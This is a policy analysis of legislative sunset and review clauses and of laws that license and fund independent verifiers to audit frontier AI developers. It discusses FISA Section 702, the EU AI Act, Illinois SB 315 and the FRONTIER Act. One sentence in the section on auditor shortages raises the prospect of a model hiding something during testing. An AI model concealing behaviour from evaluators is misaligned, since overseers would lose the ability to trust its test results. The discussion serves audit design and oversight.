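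In 2025 the House also paused the deadline for committees to act on resolutions to end an emergency, which is normally 15 calendar days. National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* (2026) quotes a rule under which no day between 9 April and 30 September 2025 counted as a calendar day for this purpose. A 15-day deadline could therefore last almost six months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, would require Congress to approve emergency declarations, taking the renewal decision away from the president.

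### Surveillance powers since 2001

When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it put expiry dates on 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions and kept for itself the decision whether to renew them. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, together with a related power from 2004.

One of the two, Section 215, let the government demand business records. The NSA secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A bill to stop this failed in the Senate in November 2014, when the expiry date was still months away. On 1 June 2015 Section 215 lapsed, and the next day Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The deadline was only part of the reason for the change, because a federal appeals court had also ruled against the programme in May. But it meant supporters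 of the old law could no longer keep it by blocking a new one. The three powers lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted longer. Since 2008 it has let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. These include messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal, which lasted only two years, made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

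In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by ten days and then, hours before the new deadline, until June. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual". The Washington Times (2026) reports that the House approved the second extension 261 to 111, after the Senate declined to take up the House's three-year renewal.

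Members of both parties helped to defeat another temporary extension of FISA Section 702 (Tucker, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June. Sledge links the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of a political loyalist to lead the intelligence agencies (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

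The surveillance has continued anyway. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a special court approves it for a year at a time, and that orders already in force remain valid after the law expires. The court approved the latest orders on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center (2026), so collection can continue until March 2027. In early December Congress was still considering whether to restore the law and whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages.

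### Why renewal becomes routine

The agency that wants a renewal usually has most of the evidence. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a government claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Outsiders can't tell how much of that information agencies could have obtained with individual court orders. The FBI also supplies the count of its own searches for Americans' messages, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. A government that wanted to extend a restriction on an AI model could similarly rely on classified tests it had run itself.

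Letting a power lapse also looks riskier to legislators than keeping it. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA warned Congress that delay would endanger lives. If an attack follows a lapse, voters will know which legislators to blame, but a legislator who renews a useless power will probably never hear about it. A certifier who is blamed only for accidents has the same reason to be too cautious.

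Deadlines also encourage legislators to combine unrelated questions in one bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to restore Section 702 inside the defence bill, which Congress has to pass every year. A member who objected to warrantless searches would then have to vote against the whole defence budget. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan. To prevent this kind of bundling, Colorado sensibly limits each sunset bill to one agency.

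Baugus and Bose estimate that completing a review and acting on it can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work. A legislature might manage that for a law on frontier AI, but not for each model or each permission that a developer gives its agents.

### When a needed safeguard lapses

An expiry date can end a restriction that most legislators want to keep. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators want to renew a safety law unchanged, 35 want to renew it with amendments, and 25 want it gone. If each group votes only for its first choice, neither version gets a majority and the law lapses, even though 75 legislators wanted to keep it in some form. The two groups that favor renewal would normally compromise, but each may hold out until the deadline, hoping the other will give in. Opponents of an AI restriction could therefore end it just by prolonging the disagreement until the restriction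 expires.

The consequences of ending a licensing requirement can take decades to appear. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981, after a sunset review. Thornton and Timmons report that the state's review office later advised several times against restoring licensing, because it saw no evidence that a licensing board could improve existing oversight. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a Colorado funeral home, and the next year the state passed a law to restore licensing. Licensing might not have prevented this, since weak inspection was also to blame. But if the office's advice was wrong, the office had not corrected it despite repeated reviews.

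Governments may also replace an expired law with something less accountable. When the main US law on export controls lapsed in 2001, the president declared a national emergency and used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In June 2026 two senators suggested a similar approach for Section 702, asking the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

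A lapse is less dangerous if an older or weaker rule takes over. Once the current Section 702 orders run out, the government can still watch foreign targets, but it will generally need a court's approval for each one. Similarly, when a law restricting a dangerous AI model to vetted users expires, a requirement for monitoring and incident reports could replace it.

### Expiry and review clauses in AI law

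The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies mainly on periodic reviews rather than expiry dates. Article 112 requires the European Commission to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must also consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. If it finds a problem but no amendment follows, the Act continues unchanged. The Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so it will partly be reviewing its own work.

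Another article gives the Commission power to amend parts of the Act, including the threshold for treating a model as a systemic risk. That power lasts five years but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, so the burden falls on whoever wants it to end.

California's SB 53, the law on developers' safety frameworks, also requires regular review but has no expiry date. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature can ignore the advice, in which case the old definitions remain.

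Utah's 2024 AI law, which required some businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. That deadline led legislators to extend the law to July 2027 and narrow the disclosure requirement.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same year, would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total.

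| Clause | Who conducts the review | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | The Act continues |
| EU Commission's power to amend the Act | Commission reports; Parliament and governments can object | The power renews for five years |
| California SB 53 | State Department of Technology | The definitions stay the same |
| Utah's AI law | State legislature | The law expires in July 2027 |
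| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Congress, with evidence from the Department of Energy | The testing programme ends |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | White House science office, with the agencies concerned | The exemption ends and the rules apply again |

Most of these intervals are long compared with the pace of AI development. If a developer releases a new model every two months, about 30 will have appeared between the EU Act's entry into force and the first full review. Seven years of testing under the Risk Evaluation Act would cover more than 40. Yearly expiry dates would keep up better, but they would give legislators more chances to miss a deadline or renew a law without reading it.

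The SANDBOX Act is meant to loosen regulation, but it puts the expiry date on the exemption, which would suit a dangerous technology. A government could clear a model for general release for one year, after which the developer would need a new verdict. Deadlock would then leave the safeguard in place. But an authority could also restrict a safe model by doing nothing, so the developer would need a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

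## Laws that license and fund independent verifiers

If a government cleared AI models for only a year at a time, somebody would have to reassess them every year, and the government institutes are too small to do that for every developer. American legislators have therefore turned to private bodies that the government would license. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on such verifiers or auditors, Virginia passed one ordering a study of them, and a Republican and a Democrat in Congress proposed a national system.

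Such a body is usually called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, claims credit for the idea in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill. The main argument for IVOs, made by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, is that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, which could then concentrate on licensing and intervene only when an AI model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

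### From licence to finding

The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would work like this:

1. Congress defines the risk. The bill covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.
2. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules. Applicants submit a plan that sets out their tests, methods and staff.
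3. The Under Secretary licenses applicants that have adequate plans and are independent of the AI industry.
4. Each of the largest developers retains a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
5. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. It lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
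6. The Commerce Department decides whether to restrict a model.

A law could make the verdict binding at the fifth step by forbidding a release until an IVO approves it. The FRONTIER Act instead puts the power to restrict a model at the sixth step. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an order restricting a model at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and federal courts could review the order. Violating it could cost up to $10 million a day. The IVO would therefore gather and weigh evidence, but the Secretary would both give the binding verdict and impose the restriction.

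This would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive every order. That would be a clear improvement on June 2026, when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with an order it never published. But officials might still be able to restrict models on other grounds.

Under the bill's criterion, an IVO must judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the threshold formula from earlier and has the same difficulty, because somebody has to supply the numbers. An IVO that valued a model's expected benefits at $20 billion would pass it despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. An IVO that valued the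 benefits at $5 billion would fail the same model. Security researchers may be good at estimating the risk, but they have no special knowledge of what a model will do for medicine or economic growth.

### What legislators have enacted

| Text | Status | Must developers undergo an assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, April 2026 | No; a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five IVOs |
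| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Yes, at least every six months |

The entries for Virginia, Connecticut and AB 1405 are based on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the laws as they stood in October.

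None of these laws has outcome data yet. California's agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, Illinois's audits start the same month, and Connecticut's pilot is only months old. A developer that releases a model every two months will release about six more before the first Illinois audit.

Illinois has the only enacted law in the table that requires a developer to give an outsider access. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* calls it the first American law to require someone outside an AI company to check the company's safety claims.

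Both federal texts come from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In their June draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act gave the licensing to the new Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. This seems unlikely to offer much protection from political pressure, given that the White House removed CAISI's leader in four days. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, so a weak federal system could hinder stronger state ones.

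### The texts on the five tests

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the verifier | Whoever wants an assessment | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The assessed party may, at market rates | Developer may | Developer retains the IVO, under federal conflict-of-interest rules |
| Access | No right of access | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
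| Who controls publication | No duty to publish findings | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | IVO sends its report to the government and the developer together |
| Does the verdict bind? | No | No | No, but the government could act on it |

California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, mostly creates a public designation that auditors can apply for. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as voluntary. An independent verification organization (IVO) must report each year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings.

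The law's one incentive for developers applies when someone sues over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't mention the audit's result, though a judge would presumably ask about it. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies verified under Connecticut's pilot can also get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

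The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes much further on access, letting the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to work on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

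But the Illinois audit checks only whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no standard for most of them. A developer that promises one weak test a year and runs it complies, while one that promises twelve strong tests and runs eleven has a deviation to explain. The audit could therefore reward modest promises, as fines for breaking a framework already do. The FRONTIER Act has a similar compliance audit for large developers, but for the very largest it adds the IVO's assessment of whether the framework is adequate.

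An unfavorable audit in Illinois can still have consequences. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, and the auditor's report would be obvious evidence. The law covers only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact trade secrets and security details, including in the copy it gives state officials. If developers redact as freely as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, officials will struggle to tell a clean audit from one whose worst evidence was redacted.

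The FRONTIER Act closes that gap by requiring the report to go to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer can't talk its IVO into softening a draft that the Commerce Department already has, although it could still try before the report is finished.

### How to separate payment from evaluation

All three texts in the table let the developer choose its verifier. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They look at five ways of paying for oversight in other fields:

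| Example | Where the money comes from | Problem for IVOs |
|---|---|---|
| US regulator of company auditors (PCAOB) | Compulsory fees from public companies and brokers | Needs a new law |
| British "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review, even if the regulator appoints the reviewer | Someone must define when a review is justified |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust that Meta funds, at first with $130 million over six years | Depends on Meta topping it up |
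| International Accord on garment factory safety | Sliding fees from the brands that sign | Brands can decline to sign |
| Health Effects Institute, on air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Funders and project reviewers have to be kept apart |

They favour compulsory fees in a common fund. Here is how it might work for three developers, with invented figures.

1. **Levy.** The developers pay $30 million, $15 million and $5 million a year, according to their size and how complicated they are to assess.
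2. **Common fund.** An administrator, which neither developers nor IVOs help to govern, puts $30 million towards assessments and $8 million into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents. The other $12 million covers shared methods, new evaluators, public reporting and running costs.
3. **Assignment.** Three IVOs submit plans for assessing the largest developer, at $3 million, $4 million and $5 million. The cheapest can't protect the developer's secrets, so it drops out. The second did last year's assessment, so the administrator rotates the job to the third. The developer can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick someone else.
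4. **Payment.** The IVO gets $1 million when it has collected its data, $2 million when it hands over its evidence and $2 million for the final report, whatever the report concludes.

Under this system the developer has no say in the next assignment, so an IVO that refuses approval no longer loses future fees. In the earlier example of a certifier paid by its clients, this would raise the approval threshold from 0.80 back to 0.90.

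The agreed price creates a different problem, because an IVO that finds something strange partway through an assessment must pay for the extra investigation itself unless the oversight body approves a bigger budget. An IVO could also do only the minimum its plan requires. The Gujarat experiment dealt with this by repeating a fifth of the measurements. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want the oversight body to inspect a random selection of assessments, along with the most consequential ones, and to make an IVO redo unsupported work at its own expense.

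They also propose that an arbitrator have the final word when a developer refuses access, and that an IVO be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. Researchers who studied IVOs for Virginia, quoted in the same paper, call an evaluation limited to what the developer shows "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

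Besides the IVOs, the design needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, bodies to certify individual evaluators, and bodies to validate their methods. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of these don't exist. The levy might be the easiest part, because Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and the FRONTIER Act would charge fees to cover its register of developers. Legislators could widen either charge to pay for the audits.

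### An auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan behind AVERI's four assurance levels. Several of its nearly 50 authors are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits. The paper says auditors should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, and should examine the whole company as well as its models.

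The levels state how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

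Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither the Illinois nor the California law specifies anything like these levels, so two auditors could sign reports under the same statute after doing very different amounts of checking. Naming a minimum level in the rules would be an easy improvement.

Their rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than the state laws. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for an auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or vice versa. Under such a rule, the METR team member who was offered a job by Anthropic during METR's assessment could not have taken it immediately. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's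 accreditation.

They are less definite about payment than Kalkar and colleagues, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They also rely more on buyers and insurers. If government agencies bought only audited models, companies could have a commercial reason to get audited even if no law required an audit before release.

### Shortage, leniency and false reassurance

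The most practical objection is that few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them already work for the developers. Accounting firms have plenty of auditors, but few who could tell whether a model was hiding something in a test. The Illinois law allows for this by accepting auditors who employ or contract with technical experts, and the FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it.

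Training more people would only partly solve the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government institutes. In these cases, evaluators who designed the work but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. A small IVO that ran its tests on a developer's free tokens would be in a similar position. A common fund could buy the computing power instead.

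The U.S. House of Representatives bill deals with the shortage by delaying the duty to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work. This is reasonable, since developers can't hire a verifier that doesn't exist. But an administration that disliked the law could keep the duty from taking effect by not licensing any IVOs.

Verifiers might also compete to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by revoking an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. Whether this works depends on how often bad verdicts are discovered. Suppose leniency protects two future fees, as in the earlier example, and losing a licence would cost 20 fees. If 5% of bad verdicts are discovered, the expected loss from leniency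 is one fee, so leniency is profitable. If inspections raise that to 20%, the expected loss is four fees, and leniency is no longer profitable. A regulator that waits for disasters will deter very little, because disasters are rare even among badly run developers.

The same clause could make IVOs too cautious. An IVO can protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of, but the Commerce Department would have trouble finding the two important recommendations in a report with 80.

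Audits can also give false reassurance. Customers may take "independently audited" to mean that someone has found the model safe, when an Illinois auditor may have found only that the company followed its own plan. A developer may use a favourable audit to share the blame for an accident, which might be easier in California and Connecticut because an audit has value in court there.

California tries to limit this by requiring its agency to state that publishing criteria doesn't endorse any AI system. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version of a system and one use, and publish the finding's limits. Brundage and colleagues would have findings lapse automatically once their assumptions stopped being true. These are good rules, but a company's advertising will probably reach more people than an audit's limitations section.

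### The dispute over effective altruism

Some critics think that AI evaluators share too many beliefs. They usually criticize effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute, because they thought his ties to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him the next month. METR began as a team inside the research group Christiano had founded. Coefficient Giving, the donor in Gyges's complaint about METR's funding, has long been the movement's largest funder and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

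Critics accuse evaluators of two opposite biases. One charge is that evaluators who already believe AI may kill everyone will exaggerate the danger and keep restrictions too long. The other is that they will go easy on Anthropic because many people there come from the same social circle. Both could be true of different people, but a critic who makes both charges at once can explain away any finding. METR's record fits neither charge very well, since in November it accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating but publicly disputed the company's position on its warning threshold.

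Third, Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators' focus on catastrophe leaves out everyday harms, such as an AI system that screens job applicants badly. They cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning of an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators and developers. Two of the four authors run a project that evaluates AI in everyday use, so they would benefit from the wider agenda they recommend. They are right about the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, which both concentrate on catastrophic risk, but their criticism is weaker against Brundage and colleagues, who include social harms.

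Nobody has a good test for ideological bias in auditors. An auditor can sell shares or decline a job but can't stop having opinions about AI, and Kalkar and colleagues leave detecting ideological conflicts to future research. Making beliefs a condition of a licence would be worse than the bias, because officials could use it to exclude critics. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for criticising the government.

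A fund administrator could more usefully give the same evidence to two verifiers who disagree about how dangerous AI is. If they reached the same finding, readers could worry less that either verifier's beliefs had influenced it. If their findings differed, each could write down which assumption made the difference, and the regulator would at least know which assumptions it had to take on trust.
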